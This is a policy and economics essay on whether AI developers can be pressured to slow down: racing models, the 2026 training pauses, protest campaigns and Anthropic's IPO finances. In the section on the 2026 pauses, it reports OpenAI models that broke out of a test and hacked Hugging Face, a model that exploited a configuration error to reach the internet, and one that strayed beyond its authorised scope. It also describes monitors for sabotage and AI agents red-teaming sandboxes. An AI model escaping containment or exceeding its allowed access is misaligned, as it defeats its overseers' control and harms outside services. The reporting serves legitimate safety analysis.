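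That doesn't mean either firm will slow down first. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows gives up α(1 − g) of its own growth without gaining the β(1 − g) it would get from a slower rival. A firm therefore gains by slowing alone only if λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. With λ at 0.9, each firm does better by pacing if the other paces and by racing if the other races. Both firms pacing and both firms racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour on its own.

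This gives three cases, and pressure on one developer has a different effect in each. If λ is below 0.5, the firms prefer racing even to joint pacing, and a leader that protesters force to slow down will soon lose its lead to a rival that doesn't want to stop. If λ is above 1, racing without restraint is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader at the threshold has its own reasons to slow down. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pressure could matter most in this range, if it changes the rival's expectations as well as the target's behaviour. A conditional pause pledge is one attempt to change both.

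### How a leader and a follower could slow down

AI developers are rarely exactly level, and Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy for when one is ahead. The follower races until it catches up. If the leader is at the threshold, it advances only as fast as the threshold does. If it is a little beyond the threshold, it pauses, sometimes after a further burst of speed. Once the firms are level, both hold back. The leader gives up its lead, and in return its rival no longer has to race to catch up.

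In their example, the leader starts at the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and can race at once for a payoff of 0.345 per dollar of current profit flow. If it waits and the rival keeps racing after drawing level, the leader gets 0.340, a loss of about 1.5 percent. The same formulas give 0.370 if the rival stops when level, a gain of about 7 percent. In this example, a leader should wait if it thinks there is even a one in five chance that the rival will reciprocate. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured g or the effective hazard for real companies. But one-sided restraint can make sense even when it probably won't work, because the leader can start racing again once it sees that the rival hasn't stopped.

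The strategy stops working once the frontier is too far above the threshold. Both firms then race even when they are level, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the existing models would be dangerous throughout the wait. An appeal to slow down is therefore more likely to succeed early.

In this model, greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favour pacing. Faster safety progress also makes racing safer, but it still favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. However, when the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing, because firms that expect each other to race can still be right to do so.

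Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can hide each new capability for a fixed period before deploying it. A firm that secretly races during that period gains a lead, and its rival finds out too late to erase that lead by racing in response. In the intermediate case, pacing can be sustained only if the hidden period is short enough. With the example's numbers and an assumed constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing breaks down once the secret lead would raise the cheating firm's profit by about 36 percent.

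Developers finish models well before they release them, so this problem arises in practice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it would help to have outside evaluators work inside a company and report on its unreleased models. They give the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Their conclusion reverses the result from *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous. In that model, a team could use the knowledge only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. If firms can react to each other, they can also use it to catch a cheater early enough for their response to hurt it.

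### More rivals, and what they believe

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, while Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, vary the number. Each of their firms divides limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off on average. Dziuda explains, in an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

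This paper is closer to Fudenberg and Koh on one developer's restraint. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. Making the commitment convincing is difficult, since rivals have no reason to change if they expect the promise to lapse. Outside pressure might help if it made the company lose staff or reputation for breaking its promise.

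Some kinds of pressure could backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because some of the money goes to safety. By the same reasoning, a boycott that cost every lab revenue would delay AGI but could also make it more dangerous by leaving less money for safety.

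The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that restraint itself makes a rival less likely to race. Their argument is about states, mainly the United States and China. They begin with the usual prisoner's dilemma, then argue that a race is more dangerous than its supporters think, and that winning is less valuable because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. In their revised payoffs, each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

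On these payoffs alone, a state with any doubt about its rival would race, because racing earns as much as restraint if the rival holds back and more if the rival races. The argument for restraint therefore depends on restraint changing what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to think it does. Racing makes an opponent believe, perhaps wrongly, that it must race to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is impossible. A state that holds back can also use deterrence and offers of cooperation to keep the other from racing.

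If a rival is certain to race when its opponent does, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers imply that restraint is the better choice as long as the rival is less than two-thirds likely to race against a restrained opponent. They warn against giving much weight to their exact numbers, but this at least shows that restraint can be worthwhile without being certain to work. They offer little direct evidence of how much restraint changes a rival's behavior, and take no position on what to do if the opponent is certain to race. Their argument also doesn't fully carry over from states to companies. A firm has less reason than a state to fear conquest, which strengthens the case for restraint, but it can't use a state's means of deterrence.

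In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, a leader that fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway may pause. A follower that fears catastrophe less may see the pause as a small chance to overtake, and race to take it. When neither fears catastrophe enough and the two are nearly level, both race. Closeness between competitors can therefore make racing more tempting in this model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes mutual pacing easier to start.

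### What decides between the models

The models differ mainly in what they assume firms can see and when they can act. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide if developers can observe each other's unreleased work and change course quickly, in which case one leader's restraint could start a joint slowdown. Gan's is better if progress is secret or a company can't easily reverse its decisions. Both situations exist in the industry, since a company can cancel a training run in a day but has committed money to chips and data centres years ahead.

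Rivals' incentives also depend on how decisive an early arrival is. In Gan's model, if a head start counts for half as much as in the baseline, racing labs put only 8 percent of compute into research and take 29 months to finish. If it counts for twice as much, they put in 95 percent and finish in under 15 months. The reward for being first is smaller when customers can easily switch between AI models, and larger when AI speeds up its owner's research. The seven-week median lead on the Capabilities Index suggests that being first has brought little lasting technical advantage so far, but it isn't evidence of whether this will hold once AI does most AI research.

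A rival's choice also depends on how dangerous its executives believe the technology is. Both models assume a company cares about catastrophe only because it would lose its future profits. Under that assumption, a chief executive who puts the risk at 5 percent would race in either model unless the safer path reduced growth only slightly. One who puts it at 75 percent could have good reason to pace, and Fudenberg and Koh note that caring about harm to society as well would make pacing easier to sustain. Public warnings are weak evidence of these beliefs, because a company can benefit from sounding cautious without acting cautiously.

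Rivals' behaviour is better evidence, but it is easy to misread. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower races at full speed until it draws level, whether or not it intends to stop then. So if a rival keeps racing after the leader slows, that does not yet show that restraint failed. The rival's behaviour becomes informative once the two are level. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level in November 2026, so if one of them had paused then, the other's next few months would have been a fair test.

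## What happened to the pace when developers paused in 2026?

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text and other data. Models are released months after pretraining starts, so the delay's effect on the frontier, and on OpenAI, won't be visible until well into 2027. Earlier pauses in 2026 are easier to judge because there are later releases and scores to compare them with.

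### What the companies stopped

Most pauses in training affected reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which a model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. In other cases, a company did not release a finished model to the public.

| Date (2026) | Developer | What it held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | The model's skill at finding security flaws | About four months |
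| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training on its latest models meant for release | An attack by its own agents, and signs that its next model was dangerous | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | To gather evidence from smaller runs first | Several weeks |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL training environments | To improve alignment and security | Several weeks |
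| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |
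| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | To get better at detecting misuse | Open-ended |

OpenAI's summer pauses came after its models broke out of a controlled test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work case by case and restarted what met its new rules, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity danger. OpenAI held back its largest training run but continued smaller runs and evaluations.

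The September pause had a similar cause. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to OpenAI's post of 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, as quoted by The Tribune. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, though some syndicated reports, including NDTV's, date the incident to 2 September.

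The Next Web reported that Claude Fable 5 also went offline on 12 June, three days after its release. This is a poor test of how a pause affects the pace of development, because Anthropic had already built the model.

The pauses can tell us something about what rivals do when a developer stops, but very little about whether a campaign can make it stop. The San Francisco march took place on 11 July, five weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, but OpenAI's explanation concerns the attack and Astra, and doesn't mention protest. Anthropic's six-week delay looks more like a free choice, since Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted it (quoted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

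### What rivals did in the meantime

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, four days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's next pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before that pause ended. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

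OpenAI released models too. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, six days after the hold on the largest run ended. That is too little time to build and test a flagship model, so most of the work on Astra must have come earlier. Most of the work behind Anthropic's and Google's launches must also have come earlier. Those launches show that rivals didn't delay finished products when OpenAI paused, but not whether they changed how fast they were developing the next ones.

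If displacement had been strong, a rival should have passed OpenAI and stayed ahead, but Anthropic did not. The two companies' best models were 0.3 points apart on Epoch AI's index in the spring and level again in November. However, Anthropic had interrupted some of its own training over the summer, so neither company trained at full speed while the other paused.

Google gained more ground. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scored about six points below the spring leaders, and by November Google was close behind or level. Critics of Amodei's essay pointed to Google's continued releases. The timing fits displacement, but it also fits an ordinary product cycle, because in the spring Google's best model was two to four months older than its rivals' and a new generation was due.

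In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers were keeping to comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos shows displacement more clearly, because a rival released a model during the delay. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave it to around forty companies. According to a later post on the same blog, *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The public got a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. But OpenAI had already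 released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about the same, on 23 April.

If Mythos was already as capable in February as Fable 5 was in June, Anthropic kept that level of capability from the public for eight to twelve weeks, until OpenAI released a model that matched it. The remaining 47 days of the hold did not delay the public frontier, so OpenAI's release cut the delay by roughly two fifths. If the February version was weaker, the hold delayed the public frontier by less. A hold on release also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research, so Anthropic's work on the next model could have continued at full speed.

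### Whether the frontier left its trend

The top score on Epoch AI's index usually rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, it would have risen from GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 in April 2026 to about 169 by 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Later that month, the leading models scored about 174, five points above the trend, equal to about four months of progress.

Refits of the index may have shifted the April score, so GPT-5, which is fixed at 150, is a safer starting point. Extending the trend from its release in August 2025 gives about 168 for 9 November 2026, and the actual figure is still six points higher. Amodei, who works in the industry, similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. The first pauses took place during those months.

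So there is no visible slowdown. But the pauses were so short that the index probably couldn't have detected their effect even if they had delayed the frontier day for day. At 14 points a year:

- an 11-day pause costs 0.4 points
- a two-week pause costs 0.5 points
- a six-week delay costs 1.6 points

A delay would have to last nearly three months to exceed the margin of error on one side of Claude Fable 5's score. If OpenAI's summer hold and September pause together set the company back two months, the frontier might have reached 176 without them, but nobody could tell this from the scores.

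Two other explanations fit the same scores. One is that OpenAI and Anthropic were level in the spring, so the earlier count of days predicts almost no delay when one of them stops, however long the pause lasts. The other is that the pauses may have slowed work that hadn't yet been released. If the lag was similar to the 117 days between o3's first results and its release, the effects of an August pause would appear in December or later. GPT-6.2 Astra is the November model most likely to have been affected by the September pause, because it came out 47 days after training restarted. It was level with the best available models, but we can't know how good it would have been, or how early it would have come out, without the pause.

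### How much time a pause costs

A company that stops one stage of training for six weeks may lose less than six weeks, because its engineers can work on other stages and its supply of chips keeps growing. If its compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a company that starts a training run six weeks late has about 17 percent more compute for it. If it uses the extra compute to finish sooner, a run that would have taken 90 days takes about 77, and the company finishes four weeks late. It could instead train a larger model and accept the full delay.

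The safeguards a company adds during a pause can delay it longer than the pause itself. OpenAI now monitors its more capable models during RL training and evaluations that involve tools, using detectors that look for signs of unauthorised access, theft and sabotage. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. At Gan's rate of growth, a lab needs about seven weeks of new chips to make that up, so the monitoring sets back the work it covers by more than three times as long as the two-week pause did. This setback happens only once, because growth then continues at the same rate. OpenAI says the computing power needed for monitoring varies a great deal between kinds of work.

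Anthropic also made lasting changes. It moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to work that includes alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). These employees had been advancing the frontier, so moving them could slow Anthropic for longer than the pretraining delay, depending on how long they stay in their new jobs. The company also says it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

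Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The wait probably delays progress by much less than two weeks for each new model, because researchers can keep using the previous one.

### Checking a pause from outside

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, as Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to use its computing power for their later training anyway. In that case the delay would have set it back little or not at all.

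There is reasonable evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. It had already told investors in October, in its share prospectus, about a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Another commenter thought that a fake pause would lead an employee to speak out. Neither point shows how much progress Anthropic gave up, because a company can truthfully report that it postponed a training run without saying what its chips and engineers did instead.

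The products that earned Anthropic's revenue weren't delayed, since the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay, but there was no sign that investors punished the company for it, as companies say they fear.

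### Promises to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed. No major developer stopped, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI that July.

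No model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until February 2024, eleven months after the letter. The labs were still building the models that would pass it, but the top scores didn't reflect that work. Since top scores can stay flat when nobody has paused, the burst of strong releases in late 2026 can't show that the pauses of that year had no effect.

The letter was a request from outsiders, but Anthropic had itself pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

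The company argues that a careful developer that stops while less careful ones continue loses its influence without making the world safer. According to a Fudan University summary, another Anthropic report from 2026 uses the same reasoning and says that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries. The estimates above support the company on pace, since they put the delay from stopping one leader at a few months at best.

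The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* grants that a cautious company can leave the frontier "without removing the frontier from the world". It concludes that the power to stop shouldn't rest only with a firm that benefits from carrying on, since competition can make even a firm's own absolute limit negotiable. It also notes that version 3 keeps Anthropic's evaluations and public commitments, so the change removed one promise and left most of the policy in place. But that promise was the part most relevant to pace, because a company can evaluate and report on every model it builds without delaying any of them.

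Removing the pledge clearly didn't rule out restraint, because nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model when it had no significant lead over OpenAI. The delay was modest, though, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice if that were true, and then to stop.

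Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. Extending it would be a harder decision than the first six-week delay. He describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its place among the leaders if it delayed for another six.

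## When does a company give in to outside pressure?

Anthropic says it chose its six-week delay freely, so the delay is weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. The Stanford economist David Baron coined the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's conduct without going through government. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), he and Daniel Diermeier describe a pressure campaign as a demand, a threat of harm if the target refuses, and a promised reward if it agrees. The target then compares what it would lose by agreeing with what it would lose by refusing.

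### The condition for a concession

A simplified version of this reasoning fits on one line. A company does best to concede when

C ≤ (p − q)H + R

C is the cost of meeting the demand, including any further demands that a concession leads to. H is the harm the campaign can do, mostly through lost sales, staff or reputation. The chance that the company suffers this harm is p if it refuses and q if it concedes. R is the value of any reward, such as public praise.

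Suppose a concession would cost $2 million, the campaign could do $10 million of harm, and there is no reward. If the chance of that harm is 50 percent when the company refuses (p) and 10 percent when it concedes (q), conceding avoids an expected $4 million of harm, so the company should concede. If the campaigners are known for never letting up and q is 40 percent, conceding avoids only $1 million, so the company should refuse.

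The threat also has to be credible. Campaigning takes time and money, so once a company has refused, activists may do better to move on to an easier target. A company that expects them to move on can ignore the threat, but groups that have carried out earlier threats are harder to ignore.

Tyler Johnston campaigned for cage-free eggs before he founded The Midas Project, which presses AI companies. His *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* is mainly about q and R. He describes how the charity Mercy for Animals publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a chicken welfare promise, although its supply chain probably still involved animal abuse. The praise showed other companies that a concession would bring some relief. Johnston contrasts this with advertisements that used AI leaders' own warnings of catastrophe against them. He feared that such attacks would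 teach executives to stop giving warnings, and labs to stop publishing safety policies that were useful but inadequate.

One commenter replied that some groups could praise a company while others attacked it, and that AI leaders wouldn't go quiet because they want to keep control of the public debate. Johnston accepted that extreme action on an issue can make moderate change easier to win, but he thought attacks on the moderate change itself did harm. In his experience, people who called cage-free eggs a scam had only made that reform harder to promote.

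The condition assumes that a company cares only about money, but managers also have their own views. Debora Spar and Lane La Mure (2003) found that companies sometimes comply against their apparent interest because managers share the activists' goals. Conviction can also lead a company to refuse. In early 2026 Anthropic would not drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the US defense secretary designated it a supply-chain risk. Refusing may have been a matter of principle, but the direct cost was also low. Government contracts brought in less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, though the company warned that the damage could spread to commercial customers.

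### How much harm protests do

In *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule used share prices to measure the harm from protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. They compared each target's price around the time of a protest with the price that general market movements would predict. Protests lowered prices, typically by about 1 percent or less. The effect was larger when the issue concerned workers or consumers, and when the protest got more media coverage.

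Companies that the media had already covered heavily were less vulnerable, probably because investors had other information about them. This is discouraging for AI campaigners. Newspapers write about OpenAI and Anthropic every day, so investors learn little from a march outside the companies' offices.

Other studies find effects of similar size or larger. Rock (2003) found that American companies lost an average of 0.82 percent of their market value, or $69.9 million, when campaigners exposed sweatshop labour. Reebok gained 1.65 percent when it agreed to phase such labour out, which suggests that investors can also reward companies that give in, though this is a single case. Pretty (2018) examined 125 of the largest corporate crises between 2008 and 2018 and found that companies ended the following year worth 5 percent less than expected. Some gained value, however, and the difference between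 gainers and losers appeared within about a week. Most protests are much smaller than these crises.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines whether companies gave in to boycotts that American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. It looks at concessions directly, whereas a fall in the share price doesn't show that a company gave in. Most of the boycotts won nothing. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. So a boycott can work through bad publicity even if few customers take part.

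Both studies probably overstate how well pressure usually works, because they drew their cases from newspapers and so missed unreported campaigns. The effect of media coverage is also hard to separate from other causes of success. Journalists may write more about a boycott because it has a strong case or a vulnerable target, and either could have produced a concession without the coverage.

### Cage-free eggs

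Campaigns against caging egg-laying hens are among the most successful examples of corporate pressure. Activists asked restaurants, caterers and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date, and threatened those that refused with protests and hostile advertising. In a 2019 analysis for the research group Rethink Priorities, Saulius Šimčikas estimated that corporate campaigns for chickens affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. The range is wide partly because he had to guess how many companies would keep their promises and what they would have done without the campaigns.

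By the mid-2020s the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups, reported that companies had fulfilled about nine in ten of the cage-free egg pledges that had come due. This figure counts companies rather than eggs, and relies largely on what the companies themselves report. Some of the largest American grocers, including Walmart and Kroger, fell behind on pledges for 2025. Still, cage-free hens rose from less than a tenth of the American flock in 2015 to about 40 percent in 2024. State laws that ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, such as California's, account for some of this increase.

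The cage-free egg campaigns began with university dining halls and other small buyers, and won over larger companies later. A small buyer uses few eggs, so conceding costs it little, and it may have no public relations staff to fight back. Each concession made the next one easier to win. Farmers with orders for cage-free eggs built more barns to produce them, which made supply more reliable for the next buyer. The growing list of companies that had given in also made the campaigners' threats more credible. After McDonald's made its pledge in September 2015, many other American companies followed within about a year.

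AI developers don't depend on each other in this way. If a small developer publishes a good method for testing models, larger ones can copy it at less expense, much as later buyers benefited from the new barns. But a small developer's decision to stop training stronger models doesn't reduce what OpenAI would lose by stopping too.

### Bounded and unbounded costs

The lesson from eggs may not carry over to AI, because the cost of switching to cage-free eggs is bounded, while an AI developer's losses from falling behind may not be. A supermarket can work out the extra cost of its eggs and pass some of it on to shoppers. Wong (2017) put the investment needed to move American egg production out of cages at $6 billion, for the whole industry over many years. Paying more for eggs this year doesn't make a supermarket worse at selling groceries next year, but an AI developer that falls behind may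 lose the customers and researchers it needs to catch up.

Jamie Harris, who studied social movements at the Sentience Institute, made the opposing case in *Corporate campaigns work* (2023). He argued that negotiation and pressure had changed companies in many industries, and that people worried about AI should learn from this record. The record may be biased towards success for the same reason as the newspaper studies. But Harris's case doesn't require AI campaigns to be just like campaigns for cage-free eggs. Some demands on AI companies are cheap to meet, and their cost is at least as clearly limited as that of a cage-free pledge.

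Another difference from eggs is that AI developers sell much of their product to other businesses. In the first half of 2026, 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* describes these customers as businesses. Even a successful boycott by individual subscribers would not affect most of the company's sales.

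Business customers can still be a weak point. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five of them brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many could cut their spending at any time. Another 48 percent of first-half revenue, which may overlap with that quarter, came through Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). A campaign could therefore press a few large customers or resellers. Individual users also matter beyond what they pay. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic telling investors that people who use its Claude models on their own go on to promote them at work.

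### What a month costs Anthropic

Anthropic published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. In November, it amended the prospectus to add revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or about $5.65 billion a month, and an operating loss of $567 million.

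Many of Anthropic's costs are fixed. It has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion, largely regardless of how much computing capacity it uses. Daily Sabah says these contracts last seven to ten years, which works out to $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion a month if the payments are spread evenly. Other contracts are more flexible, such as an agreement with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel at 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. But in the short run, a company that slows down loses sales without saving much on chips.

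New models drive those sales, and Anthropic told investors that overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A delay wouldn't cost the company all of the 80 percent of revenue that comes from models less than six months old, because many customers would keep paying for the previous model, though they might pay less. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI cut its own prices fivefold in July.

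We can use these figures to compare some demands with some threats. The estimate for publishing a document assumes that ten employees, each costing $1 million a year, spend a month on it. The estimates for a delay assume that growth stops for a month and then resumes. They use growth rates of 4 percent a month, which the former analyst Henry Blodget calculated for September, and about 14 percent, the average implied by the second- and third-quarter totals.

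| Event | Rough cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety document | $0.8 million, once |
| A tenth of subscribers leaving | $96 million a month |
| Delaying a new model by a month, at 4 percent growth | $230 million in the first month |
| Delaying a new model by a month, at 14 percent growth | $770 million in the first month |
| Cutting off customers who break its rules as soon as they start | $280 million to $400 million a month |
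| A tenth of usage-based revenue moving to a rival | $470 million a month |

A month-long boycott by a tenth of subscribers would cost Anthropic more than a hundred times as much as a safety document. Anthropic should therefore publish the document even if it sees only a one in fifty chance that such a boycott would happen and that publishing would prevent it. The same boycott wouldn't justify a month's delay unless it lasted several months or damaged the company in other ways. The document is cheap only if it doesn't commit the company to much. If it includes a promise to stop training under certain conditions, the company has to count the possible cost of stopping.

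A change in practice can cost a company as much as a delay, as the row on rule-breaking customers shows. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them.

These monthly figures exclude a delay's effect on the company's long-term prospects. In Gan's baseline model, a lab that delays alone by one month loses about 2.75 percent of its expected value, before counting any benefit from lower risk. If all three labs delay together, each loses only 0.25 percent. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic's value was expected to exceed $1 trillion. At that value, a month's delay would cost Anthropic $27.5 billion if it delayed alone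 and $2.5 billion if its rivals also delayed.

A 1 percent fall in Anthropic's share price, at the upper end of what King and Soule found for a typical protest, would reduce its market value by $10 billion. If the loss lasted and Anthropic could avoid it only by conceding, it would be large enough to justify a month's delay that rivals matched, but far too small to justify delaying alone. This comparison favours asking for a conditional pause, but it relies on Gan's assumptions about the value of arriving early.

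In the same model, a year's delay alone costs the company about 27 percent of its value. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the cost of falling behind has a limit. But even a one-year delay would cost many times the harm that researchers have measured from protests.

Anthropic describes the disadvantage of slowing down alone in similar terms. Besides warning about losing ground to less careful competitors, it told investors in the prospectus that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, though it expects the market to reward safe systems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. By his account, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals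 unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

A prospectus has to emphasise what could go wrong, so these warnings may overstate how much a short delay would hurt. Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had delayed training to protect its technology from theft, and managers evidently thought the protection was worth the wait. A campaign for better security may therefore win some delay as well, because the company has its own reasons to want the security.

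### How a stock-market listing changes the pressure

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day, but we can't tell from the price whether they had any effect, because King and Soule's method compares a share price with its usual behaviour and these shares had no trading history.

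Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, its share price will show how investors react to bad publicity. Each of the seven co-founders owns shares worth more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, so a 1 percent fall costs each of them at least $200 million on paper. They may care less about this than most founders, since they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. A listed company must also publish regular accounts and disclose serious risks, which gives campaigners better information about its weak points. Private companies are less exposed to these pressures, and in October OpenAI planned to stay private until 2027.

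But the listing also makes Anthropic better able to withstand a campaign. It raised $81 billion from the public and another $26 billion from companies including Nvidia and Google. The total equals about 19 months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has committed far more than that to future computing capacity, but a boycott is still unlikely to leave it short of cash soon.

New shareholders can't easily force a change of course either. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on major decisions, and a majority of them decides how to use those votes. Four people could therefore resist investors who want the company to be more careful or to hurry. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh its stated mission against profit. This gives its directors some legal protection if they accept a costly safeguard, but doesn't oblige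 them to grant any particular demand.

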